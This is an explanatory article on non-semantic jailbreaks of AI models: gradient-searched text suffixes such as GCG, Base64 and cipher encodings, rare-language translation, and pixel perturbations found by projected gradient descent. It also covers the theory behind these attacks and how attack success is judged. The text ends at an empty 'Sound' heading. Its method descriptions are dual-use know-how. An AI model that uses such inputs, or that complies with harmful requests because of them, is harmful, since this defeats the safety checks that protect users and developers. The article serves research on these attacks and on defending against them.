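# Adversarial strings and perturbations that bypass the safety training of AI models

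## What non-semantic attacks are and what safety training does

A non-semantic attack is an input whose form, rather than its meaning, makes an AI model do what its developers trained it to refuse. The input may be a request followed by a string of unrelated word fragments, a photograph with pixel changes too small to see, a recording with faint noise added, or a question with some of its letters swapped. These changes give the model no reason to comply, whereas a persuasion jailbreak is a readable prompt, such as a role-play, a false pretext or an argument, that gets past the same training by its meaning. The word "jailbreak" alone covers both kinds of attack. Persuasion jailbreaks resemble something that works on people, but it is much less obvious why junk characters should turn a refusal into an answer. The explanations depend on how these models process text and how developers teach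 them to refuse.

### From text to probabilities

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A common English word usually takes one token, while the same word misspelt may take three or four. The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a long list of numbers adjusted during training so that tokens with similar uses tend to have similar lists. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes open models that accept images as well as text. In these models, a vision network turns the image into numbers, and another trained component converts those numbers into a form that the language model processes like token embeddings.

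The model passes the embeddings through many layers of arithmetic. The intermediate numbers are its activations, and researchers can look in them for a direction (a particular pattern of increases and decreases) whose strength goes with some behaviour, such as refusing. At the end comes a probability for every token in the vocabulary: how likely that token is to come next. The system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole reply y₁ … yₘ to an input x is therefore a product,

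p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₘ | x, y₁ … yₘ₋₁),

in which every factor after the first depends on the words of the reply so far. A reply that has already opened with "Sure, here is" makes a different continuation likely than one that opened with "I'm sorry".

A gradient shows how fast a measure of error, called the loss, would rise or fall if each number in a calculation changed slightly. Training computes the gradient for the model's weights, the numbers that define the model, and adjusts them to lower the loss. An attacker can run the same calculation with the weights held fixed to find which changes to the input would make a desired reply more likely. With an image, the attacker can adjust the pixels slightly. Text is harder because there is no token halfway between "cat" and "car", so the gradient can only help identify which token swaps are worth trying. These methods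 need white-box access, meaning access to the weights and gradients. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and look at outputs.

### How developers teach a model to refuse

Pretraining, the long first phase of training, teaches a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, mostly from the internet. The resulting base model continues whatever text it is given and has not been trained to refuse requests. It learns to refuse during the fine-tuning that follows.

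Fine-tuning usually starts with supervised examples. Developers collect prompts paired with good responses, which for harmful prompts are refusals, and train the model to produce those responses using the same next-token loss as in pretraining. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that the supervised data for OLMo 2, a language model with public training data, includes 10,983 examples from one safety and non-compliance set and 50,000 from another. Preference training comes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses, and developers train a second model to predict their preferences. They then train the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation skips the second model and trains the language model directly on pairs of a chosen and a rejected response. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) builds such pairs by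 having the model answer each harmful prompt several times. When the model has produced both a natural refusal and an unsafe answer, the refusal becomes the chosen response and the unsafe answer the rejected one.

Safety training works well on ordinary requests. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) followed OLMo 3, the successor model, through its published training stages. On SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good responses, the rate for the instruction-following version was 3.0%. It rose again after preference optimisation, and the final version's rate was 3.9%. The stages differ in both data and method, so these figures can't isolate the effect of each method, but the drop had already occurred by the end of supervised fine-tuning.

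Nearly all of these examples are in natural language, because human raters must be able to read what they compare and developers prepare for the attacks they expect. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), the paper that introduced the suffix-search method GCG, describes most alignment training as aimed at "natural" attacks, in which a human operator tries to trick the model by hand. The examples also can't cover every possible string, since twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can form about 10⁹⁰ different strings and a safety dataset has perhaps tens of thousands of entries.

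### Where the line runs

Carlini and colleagues drew an early distinction between "social-engineering" attacks, which trick a model into a harmful role, and their own optimised inputs, which they made no effort to keep meaningful. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine rewording an input without changing its content. A role-play prompt should still work because its effect comes from the role it describes, while a string that depends on its exact tokens should fail. Some inputs are hard to classify even with this test.

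Some adversarial suffixes, which are strings found by search and appended to a request, are partly readable. They still count as non-semantic because putting their readable meaning in plain English produces only a fraction of the effect. The GCG paper prints a fragment of one that can be read, roughly, as an instruction to repeat the first sentence with "Sure" in front, which is close to the search's target. In the paper's 2023 tests, asking in plain English for a reply with that kind of opening produced the harmful behaviour in 5.7% of cases from GPT-3.5 and 13.1% from GPT-4, compared with 1.8% and 8.0% for the request alone. The best single suffixes reached 47.4% and 34.5%.

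Base64 and cipher text are also non-semantic attacks, but unlike suffixes, they work only if the model is capable enough to read the code. Base64 is a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, and anyone with a decoder can recover the message. In 2023, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt reported in *Jailbroken* that GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 would answer some requests written in Base64 that they refused in English. The decoded message adds no pretext or argument to the original request, so the encoding is what got it through. The US standards institute NIST (2025) instead classifies attacks by how the attacker makes the input, putting encodings and ciphers with role-play under "manual methods" and optimised strings in a separate class. Both classifications are reasonable, but only one based on what the input does to the model is relevant to what the training achieved.

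A misspelt request counts as a non-semantic attack for the same reason a cipher does, and it is a simpler case because a person can read it without help. Replacing a word with a synonym, such as "pilfer" for "steal" (Wei and colleagues' example), fits neither category well, because the spelling is normal and the meaning is nearly unchanged, but the milder word changes the tone.

A request translated into a rare language such as Zulu is the least clear example of a non-semantic attack, because a Zulu speaker would read it as an ordinary sentence. It still counts as one because translation gives the model no new reason to comply, so the attack can succeed only if the model's refusal fails to carry over to an unfamiliar form. This is also the attack that developers can most easily treat with more training data of the usual kind. *How I Aligned Your Model* does this by generating safety examples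 in many languages from templates.

### Image classifiers and text triggers before 2023

These techniques are older than chatbots. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) studied networks that classify images. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel within its valid range. For each network and image they studied, they found a barely visible change that worked. In one set of altered photographs, the network labeled every image "ostrich".

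Their experiments also compared optimised changes with random noise. On handwritten digits, a network was still right 51% of the time under noise so heavy that people could hardly read the images. Optimised changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero. The networks were therefore fragile only in particular directions, which random sampling would seldom hit but optimisation finds quickly. Different networks also shared some of these directions. Images made to fool one digit classifier caused errors in others at rates from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair.

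Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, applied the idea to text. They represented each character as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single one marking which character it is. Replacing character a with character b changes the vector by −1 at a's position and +1 at b's, so the gradient estimates the change in loss as the slope at b minus the slope at a. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network to rank every possible swap, whereas a naive search would need a separate run for each. To fool a news classifier, the method had to change about 4% of the characters on average. Human readers' accuracy fell from 87.5% on the original texts to 85.7% on the altered ones.

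The method was hard to apply to whole words. Changing "good" to "bad" in a film review should change the classifier's answer, so Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only near-synonyms as replacements. Under that rule they could build only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the test reviews they tried. The GCG paper suggests that this requirement is part of why attacks on chatbots came late. Junk text proves little against a classifier, because changing the text can change the correct answer. But an attacker trying to get past a chatbot's refusal can append any text, because the harmful request remains in place.

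*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) describes a search for one short sequence that would work in front of any input, rather than a particular one. The search looked for a sequence that lowered the loss for a chosen wrong answer, averaged over a whole dataset. With a single ordinary word added, a model's accuracy at recognising that one sentence follows from another fell from about 90% to under 1%. The paper also reports a prefix that made GPT-2, a text generator from before safety training was usual, produce racist text whatever the user wrote next. A prefix found on the small version of GPT-2 also worked on a larger one.

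*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) then used almost the same search for a benign purpose, looking for trigger words that would reveal what a language model had learned in pretraining. A model called RoBERTa judged the sentiment of film reviews with 85.2% accuracy when given a prompt written by a person, and with 91.4% accuracy when given a string of unrelated words found by the search. Strings that mean nothing to a reader can therefore steer a model towards correct answers as well as forbidden ones, which is a reason to be careful about the word "malfunction". The result suggests that sensitivity to odd strings is a general feature of these models and that safety training inherits it. In 2023, GCG combined HotFlip's gradient estimate with AutoPrompt's search to get past models' refusals.

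### Who sends the input

Carlini and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attacker. A malicious user types the input himself, wants the forbidden answer for himself, and has no need to hide what he is doing. He controls his own message but not the markers that the application adds to show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. A malicious third party plants his input in an email, web page or image that an honest user's assistant will later process. This often harms the honest user, for example when the assistant forwards private mail. NIST calls the first kind of attack a direct prompting attack and the second indirect prompt injection.

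For non-semantic inputs, the difference between the two attackers matters mostly because one of them may need to hide the input. Fifty characters of gibberish are no drawback to someone typing them into the model himself, but a colleague who opens a document containing them may become suspicious. An imperceptible change to an image avoids this problem. Universal strings make attacks easier for both attackers, as Wallace and colleagues pointed out, because using one requires neither access to the model's weights nor the skill to find the string.

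### Attack success rates and their judges

Nearly every result in this field is an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests on which the attack obtained the refused behaviour. The simplest way to judge success is a keyword search that counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, even if the reply is nonsense or politely changes the subject. Wei and colleagues avoided part of this problem by labelling replies by hand in three classes, using "unclear" when the model had misunderstood the request or gone off topic.

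Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, measured the damage. An earlier paper had reported 43% success against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic; when they repeated the attack, the full answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They then had five people rate each of 1,361 replies between 0 and 1 for how far the attack had succeeded. Keyword matching overshot the human ratings by 0.48 on average, and its ranking of the attack methods correlated *negatively* with the human one. Their own judge, a language model with written instructions, computes

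score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the two quality ratings run from 0 to 1, so that an empty answer scores no better than a refusal. It overshot by 0.01. Part of the gap has a cause of its own, since they also found that jailbreaks which get past safety training tend to make the model less competent.

A lenient judge can still make an attack look strong. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open models and scored them with a keyword search, a trained classifier and a language model following the StrongREJECT instructions. Translation into rare languages came first of the eight under keywords, at 96.0%, and last under the StrongREJECT instructions, at 2.7%. On one model, 31 of the 50 replies they reviewed had merely translated the request back into English. Their figures for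 GCG suffixes, with the rate for the same requests and no attack in brackets, are less extreme but still uncomfortable:

| Judge | Llama 2-7B | Vicuna-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 34% (0%) | 90% (30%) | 74% (8%) |
| Trained classifier | 4% (0%) | 36% (4%) | 24% (0%) |
| StrongREJECT instructions | 18% (0%) | 34% (24%) | 28% (0%) |

On Vicuna, the suffix appears to add 60 percentage points by the keyword count but only 10 (five of the fifty requests) by the StrongREJECT count. Nguyen and colleagues did not try to reproduce the original GCG results, and nobody has validated their judge against human ratings, so the table is better evidence about judges than about GCG. The judges also don't rank consistently from lenient to strict. The classifier gave a science-fiction role-play attack a success rate of zero, while the StrongREJECT instructions gave it 37.3%.

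*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that the strongest judges break the decision into parts, as StrongREJECT does, while weaker ones give a single overall verdict. Non-semantic attacks can confuse the judge as well as the target model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) lists garbled suffixes and obfuscated inputs among the known weaknesses of language-model judges.

The number of attempts affects the measured success rate as much as the judge does. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, so an attack that works once in a hundred times reaches about 60% in 90 attempts. Even unmodified requests can succeed when repeated. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 fifty harmful requests in their original wording, a hundred times each, and the StrongREJECT-style judge scored at least one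 reply as a success for half of the requests. Any method that samples many variants has to beat that baseline to show that the variants themselves help.

### Three senses of depth

People who call safety training "shallow" may mean any of three things. Output depth is how many tokens into a response the training has changed the model's probabilities. Carlini and colleagues noticed that once a model begins its reply with harmful text, it continues without further pushing, as we would expect if training had mostly changed the opening words. Internal depth is how much of the model's computation the training has changed, rather than just adding one signal that somebody could remove. Some claims about internal depth are stronger than the evidence supports. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats the idea that safety training changes behaviour but leaves the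 underlying representations largely alone as a hypothesis tied to particular models and interventions. Input coverage is how much of the space of possible inputs the refusal extends to. Wei and colleagues explain Base64 attacks in terms of coverage. The model learned to read Base64 in pretraining, but safety training probably contained nothing so unnatural, so the model could understand these requests without having learned to refuse them. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) adopts the same account and describes safety training as prone to overfitting the patterns in its limited data.

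An attack can expose one of these weaknesses without touching the others. A model whose refusals involve every layer and hold for a thousand tokens might still answer a request in cipher if all its safety examples were in English prose. That would reveal a gap in coverage but nothing about the other two. In prefilling, someone writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. The request can be plain English of the sort the model trained on, so if the attack works, the fault lies in output depth. Results from adversarial suffixes are harder to interpret. The search looks for an input that the training never covered, but it usually aims only at an affirmative target, the compliant opening words, and relies on the model to continue from there. A high success rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the cause is poor coverage, poor output depth or both.

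## Mathematical reasons to expect such inputs

Mathematical arguments give reason to expect non-semantic attacks on almost any safety-trained model, but the arguments vary in quality. Some apply much better to images than to text, and the best-known theorem about language models concerns readable prompts. None of them shows how hard it is to find an input that works.

### Counting the strings

Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁰² twenty-token strings, compared with the count of about 10⁹⁰ given earlier. Safety training can include only a tiny fraction of these, so a model's response to almost any suffix depends on how that training generalises.

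This alone does not prove that such inputs exist. Almost every sentence a model processes is also new to it, and it usually handles them well. A model that had learned to refuse harmful requests whatever text came after them would refuse with all 10⁹⁰ suffixes, even if its training had included only a handful.

The proportion of strings that work is unknown. If it were one in 10⁶⁰, there would be 10³⁰ working suffixes, but nobody would find one by chance. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) restarted GCG from different random seeds to get 100 distinct suffixes for each of 100 harmful prompts. Success varied widely with the model, the prompt and the suffix, and some suffixes failed on their own prompt but worked on others. So working strings are not one-off accidents, at least on the weaker models.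 But GCG uses gradients to search for strings that work, so we can't infer from its results how common they are among all strings.

### Many small changes in one direction

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, began with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Write the score as w·x. Adding a perturbation η changes it by w·η. If no single value may change by more than ε, the attacker does best by moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which raises the score by

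ε × m × n,

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of input values. The limit on each change stays the same however large the input is, but the total effect grows with n.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose each weight has size 0.01 and each value moves by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. If every change matches the sign of its weight, the score rises by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel and the typical total is √150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 0.015. If the score is the log-odds of a label, a rise of 5.9 takes the label's probability from 5% to 95%, while a rise of 0.015 barely changes it. Szegedy and colleagues had found the same contrast between optimised changes and noise.

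The weakest step in the argument is the one from linear models to deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it by treating a network as if it were linear. They computed the gradient once and moved every pixel by the same amount in the direction of the gradient's sign. One network then misclassified 89.4% of the altered handwritten digits, so it must have been close enough to linear for the shortcut to work. But a deep network can in principle represent a function that stays flat around each training example, though ordinary training does not require it to. When they included images altered by the attack in the training, the error rate fell to 17.9%, whereas training with random noise of the same size left it at 86% to 90%. The argument also assumes that weights keep their size as the number of inputs, n, grows. If the average weight shrank in proportion to 1/n, the total effect would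 not grow.

The argument is much weaker for text. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, each token's embedding has 4,096 numbers, so a twenty-token suffix has 81,920. Perfect alignment would require choosing the sign of each one independently. But choosing twenty tokens from a list of 128,000 is equivalent to only about 340 yes-or-no choices, and replacing one token changes thousands of numbers at once, many of them in the wrong direction.

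### Fragile cues and crowded features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that networks give weight to patterns that mean nothing to people because those patterns carry real information. In the paper's definitions, a feature is any function f that turns an input x into a number, and the label y is +1 or −1. A feature is useful if E[y·f(x)] > 0, meaning that it agrees with the label on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input. A *non-robust* feature is useful but not robustly useful. Training for accuracy rewards robust and non-robust features equally.

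The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each training image was altered imperceptibly until a standard network put it in a different class, and was then relabelled with that class. In the stricter version, the wrong labels followed a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog a cat, so the visible content was consistently paired with the wrong answer. A new network trained only on these images still classified 43.7% of ordinary, unaltered test images correctly, compared with 10% by chance and 95.3% after normal training. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help classify real photographs. When the wrong labels were chosen at random, accuracy was 63.3%, though Gabriel Goh later found that a little of the visible information had leaked into that version.

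Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial examples exploit no useful feature, including ones Preetum Nakkiran had built. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects to calling the exploited features "useful", arguing that if they were as good as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. All of this work is on image classifiers. For text, the closest parallel is AutoPrompt, whose strings of unrelated words led a model to correct answers more often than a readable prompt did.

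A network may also be sensitive in odd directions because it stores many features in little space. Superposition is the representation of more features than there are dimensions. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles, so they interfere. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ (with length 1), the network's reading of feature j is

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ·vⱼ), summed over every other feature i.

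On ordinary inputs few features are active at once, so their overlaps add little to any one feature's reading, and the network can learn to ignore this small sum. An attacker can activate many features slightly, each with the sign that does the most damage. If a feature overlaps by 0.05 with each of 400 others and the attacker raises each of those by 0.1, the feature's reading rises by 2, although each contributes only 0.005. This is the same sum as Goodfellow and colleagues', with overlaps in place of weights.

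Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, varied the amount of superposition in toy networks that represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. Vulnerability to adversarial examples generally rose with superposition, and training on such examples reduced both. They could not set superposition directly in a real image classifier, so they could show only that more robust versions seem to have less of it by an indirect measure.

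In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) predicted the most damaging perturbation from the overlaps between features alone. Their prediction had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the perturbation a gradient attack found, where 1 means the same direction and random directions scored 0. All thousand attacks failed on a toy network they gave one dimension per class. Between networks whose training data pushed them towards the same arrangement of features, 98% of attacks transferred, compared with 5% when the data did not constrain the arrangement.

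Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability, but they do not conclude that it is necessary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that their evidence from deep networks is correlational, and that their control removed the overlap by changing the network's width relative to the number of classes. Language models meet the basic condition for superposition, since Llama 3 has to score over 128,000 tokens from 4,096 numbers. The experiments did not test whether superposition causes refusals to fail.

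### Behaviours that training makes rare but not impossible

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, approached the problem from the model's output probabilities. Their framework, Behaviour Expectation Bounds, gives every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and treats the model's distribution over text as a mixture:

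P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

Here P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad one before anyone enters a prompt. Safety training makes α small. The theorem needs α to be above zero and adds two conditions:

- P₋ has an average score of γ or lower, with γ below zero, after *every* possible prompt.
- Text sampled from P₋ keeps giving itself away. On average, each new sentence is more probable under P₋ than under P₊ by a factor whose logarithm exceeds some fixed β.

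Then for any ε > 0 there is a prompt after which the whole model's expected score is below γ + ε, and a length of

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences is enough. In words, if bad behaviour is rare but possible, and distinct enough from good behaviour, then a sufficiently long prompt brings it out.

The proof uses Bayes' rule. After a prompt s, the odds that the model is continuing as P₋ are α/(1 − α) multiplied by P₋(s)/P₊(s). Each sentence sampled from P₋ multiplies those odds by roughly e^β, so they soon become large even if α is tiny. For Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated log 1/α at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives a prompt length of between two and seven sentences. Making the bad component a thousand times rarer would add fewer than one and a half sentences, even at the lowest β. Generating n replies and keeping the best-behaved one adds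 only (log n)/β sentences.

The mixture assumption is the weakest part of the proof. Any distribution can be split in two, so the argument depends on the conditions placed on the mixture. These are fairly plausible for a base model, which learned from many kinds of sources and continues an abusive forum thread with more abuse. But safety training teaches a model how to reply to prompts, and the model could learn to refuse *more* firmly as the user's text gets worse. Bad text would then no longer count as evidence for P₋ in the way the proof requires.

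Nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to make disagreeable statements and fed passages from the copy to the original. The original drifted towards the copy's behaviour over about three sentences, close to what their fitted values predicted. This fits the theory, but a model could imitate its context without being a mixture, and disagreeable remarks are very different from dangerous instructions. The same test on the base model gave a β about a fifth as large. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out.

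The theorem also supports a different kind of attack from the junk strings at issue here, because the prompts it guarantees are samples of badly behaved prose. A junk string would work in the same way if P₋ gave it a far higher probability than P₊ did, but the proof doesn't show that such strings exist. *Mission Impossible* (2024) also proves that jailbreaks survive preference training, but it assumes that the model gives meaningful output for plausible prompts, so it isn't much help with junk strings either.

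### How success grows with the number of tries

An attacker with no access to P₋ or to gradients can still keep trying random variations of a request. If each try on a given request succeeds with probability p, the chance of k failures in a row is (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially with k. Yet measured failure rates, averaged over many requests, often fall much more slowly, roughly as a power of k.

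Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the difference by the spread of p across requests. If every request had p = 0.05, all 100 tries would fail for about 0.6% of requests, and all 1,000 would fail for practically none. If p were instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate would be 1/(k + 1), which is still about 0.1% after 1,000 tries, because requests with p near zero account for most of the remaining failures. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, failure falls as k⁻ᵇ exactly when the density of p near zero behaves like pᵇ⁻¹. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this kind of reasoning to forecast the success rate at many tries by fitting a Beta distribution to p from a few tries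 per request.

An adversarial suffix may change how quickly an attacker's failure rate falls with the number of attempts, k. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) proved in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* that this rate falls as a power of k if some requests remain almost perfectly safe. They also showed that the decline gains an exponential factor once even the safest request has some minimum chance of an unsafe answer. In their experiments, adding a suffix to requests produced this faster decline for a small Llama model, while a stronger GPT model stayed close to a power law under attack.

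Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both halves of this picture. He models each request as having a fixed barrier to unsafe output, plus a second barrier whose height depends on the random change, which gives a curve with no constant exponent. In his data on small open models, the exponent drifted from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 at several hundred. He attributes the exponential decline to small test sets, because once every request but the hardest has been broken, the average follows that last request. The exponential part did begin earlier when he used fewer requests. From 100 tries he predicted survival at 10,000 to within a factor of about 1.2, while the Beta method was off by a factor of 1.7 to 2. His main judge was poor (on one model, people rated only 14% of the replies it flagged as harmful), but the curve fitted about as well with a stricter judge. Halder and colleagues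 may still be right about suffixes, since Biroli's data come from random changes. A suffix that makes the hardest request easier to break would also make the exponential part begin sooner, so their curves alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

All these laws assume that each try is independent of the last. GCG violates this assumption because it uses the result of each step to choose the next, and Biroli explicitly excludes GCG. Research on guided searches has so far mostly fitted curves to data. For example, *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* fits success against the attacker's computing effort with a curve that rises quickly and then levels off.

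The mathematics makes some predictions that experiments can check. Aligned changes should work far better than random ones, especially on images. Models with similar features should share weaknesses, and any request with a nonzero chance of success should eventually succeed if repeated. But a working input can exist and still be out of reach, just as every encrypted file has a key that nobody can guess. Only experiments can show whether a suffix takes minutes to find or more computing power than anyone has, because that depends on how well gradients or plain trial and error guide the search.

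## Gradient attacks on images, sound and embeddings

Pixels, sound samples and embedding vectors can change by tiny amounts, so an attacker can follow the gradient directly instead of choosing among tokens. In 2023, researchers found reliable ways to break models with images slightly before they could do the same with strings.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). An earlier method from Goodfellow and colleagues changed every pixel's value once, in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. PGD takes many smaller steps of the same kind and recomputes the gradient after each.

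The attacker first chooses a target reply y, for example "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", to go with a request q. The loss is L(x) = −log p(y | x, q), which is small when the image x makes the target likely. One run of the model can score the whole target, because the attacker supplies its earlier words instead of waiting for the model to produce them. The attacker then computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the pixels and updates the image. *Attention Hijacking* (2026) gives the usual two-part update, a step followed by a projection, which together amount to

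xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ − α × sign(∇L(xₖ))).

Here α is the step size, and "clip" keeps each pixel within ε of its original value and within the range an image can hold. Suppose a pixel has brightness 120 out of 255, the step is one level and the limit is eight. If raising the pixel's brightness would raise the loss, the attack lowers it to 119. After eight steps in the same direction it reaches 112, and clipping stops it from going lower. The attacker repeats the update until the model gives the target reply or time runs out.

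### Text attacks that missed known solutions

Carlini and colleagues tested text attacks first, in June 2023. They took harmless conversations from a public dataset, picked one to three tokens of abusive text as the target, and used two existing search methods to alter up to 30 tokens of the user's message. The better method, ARCA, made GPT-2 produce the abuse in 67% of cases when the altered tokens came before the user's question and 84% when they came after it. On Vicuna, a chatbot that its developers had fine-tuned to decline harmful requests, ARCA's success rates were 6% and 8%. The other method, GBDA, never succeeded in more than 1% of cases on Vicuna.

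These figures seem to reflect a weak attack rather than successful safety training. In the same experiment, ARCA succeeded only 2% of the time on LLaMA, the model from which Vicuna derives, when the altered tokens came before the question (61% when they came after). LLaMA had no safety training, yet in the first arrangement the attack succeeded slightly less often on it than on the safety-trained model.

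Carlini and colleagues tested two attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on problems with known solutions. They took short passages from Wikipedia, put up to a million token sequences in front of each, one at a time, and recorded GPT-2's next token. After "Barack", for instance, the model nearly always continues with "Obama", but if the text before it is "The first name [", a closing bracket becomes likely. They chose continuations that appeared for about one sequence in a million and used the attacks to search for sequences that produced them. Brute force had already found an answer each time, so a perfect attack would score 100%. ARCA scored 11.1% and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they scored 30.6% and 9.5%.

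The test showed that a failed search was very poor evidence that a model had no weak spots. It used GPT-2 and harmless targets, because brute force on a larger model would have taken too much compute, so it can't show that Vicuna had any weak spots.

Images gave a much clearer result. Carlini and colleagues attacked three open systems that add vision to a language model (MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter), starting from random noise and using PGD to make the reply begin with a chosen piece of abuse. It worked every time on every model. They set no real limit on the change to the image but measured how much the attack had used, and it was small. LLaVA needed the least, between about a fifth and a third of what the others needed. (The paper calls this a tenfold difference, which is more than its own averages support.)

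From these results they conjectured that a better text search could also make a safety-trained model produce harmful output. They reasoned that the image attacks proved some embeddings cause such output, and that the text attacks were missing solutions known to exist. But the image attacks do not prove that a harmful string exists. An image reaches the language model as vectors that need not match any token, so a harmful vector could exist with no harmful string near it. GCG supplied the better search the following month, and the conjecture turned out to be right.

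### One image for many requests

An image that forces one particular reply is of limited use to an attacker. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, looked for one that would work with many requests. They collected 66 abusive sentences y₁ … y₆₆ and used PGD to minimise

−log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x) − … − log p(y₆₆ | x),

with no request in the prompt at all. Then they showed the finished image to MiniGPT-4 alongside 40 harmful requests, sampled ten replies to each, and judged them by hand. Without a limit on pixel changes, compliance rose from 26.2% to 78.5% for attacks on social groups, from 48.9% to 91.1% for disinformation, and from 50.1% to 84.0% for violence and crime. The starting rates matter here. MiniGPT-4 was already answering about half of the requests in two of the categories, so there was not much refusal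 to remove.

The spread to other topics is still surprising, because none of the 66 sentences gives instructions for a crime. Qi and colleagues explain it by comparing the attack to prompt tuning, which adapts a model to a task by training a few input vectors on examples while the weights stay fixed. MiniGPT-4 turns each image into 32 such vectors, so adjusting the pixels has much the same effect as training the vectors, and the abusive sentences act as examples of a general mode of bad behaviour. That mode resembles the badly behaved component in Wolf and colleagues' theorem, though the experiment doesn't establish that the model contains one.

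For comparison, they used AutoPrompt's method and the same 66 sentences to search for 32 text tokens. This took about twelve times as much computing and did worse in every category. For violence and crime, it lowered compliance to 24.0%. They did not conclude that text is inherently safer, because a better search might find text that works as well.

In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) made that comparison with the better search, GCG. They tested a LLaVA model built on Llama 2 chat, which had much more safety training than Vicuna. They trained images for several purposes, including making the model answer any question with one exact sentence and making it comply with harmful requests. For the text attack, they gave GCG 32 tokens, as many as an image occupies in this model.

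| Attack | Exact sentence | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 0% | 4% |
| Image, pixels change by up to 2 levels of 255 | 0% | 8% |
| Up to 4 levels | 94% | 76% |
| Up to 8 levels | 99% | 92% |
| Up to 32 levels | 100% | 90% |
| No limit | 100% | 64% |
| GCG text suffix | 13.5% | 82% |

The success rate jumps when the limit on changes to the image rises from two levels to four, which is still hard to see, but falls when the limit is removed. Bailey and colleagues examined the failures and suspected that the image had been optimised too closely for its training task, because the model repeated the compliant opening and then didn't answer. The attacker wants an answer, but the attack optimises for an affirmative opening, and a strong enough optimiser can produce the opening without the answer.

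The gap between text and image attacks is also much smaller in the last column than in the middle one. Making a model output an exact sentence requires fine control, which GCG mostly lacked. Getting past a refusal required far less control, and text attacks were nearly good enough to do it.

Another of their images made the model behave as if the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome. When asked which river runs beside the tower, it named the Tiber. This worked on 85% of test questions when there was no limit on how much the pixels could change. The images were specific to the models used to train them, and those meant to produce an exact sentence failed every time on a model not used in training.

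### Sound

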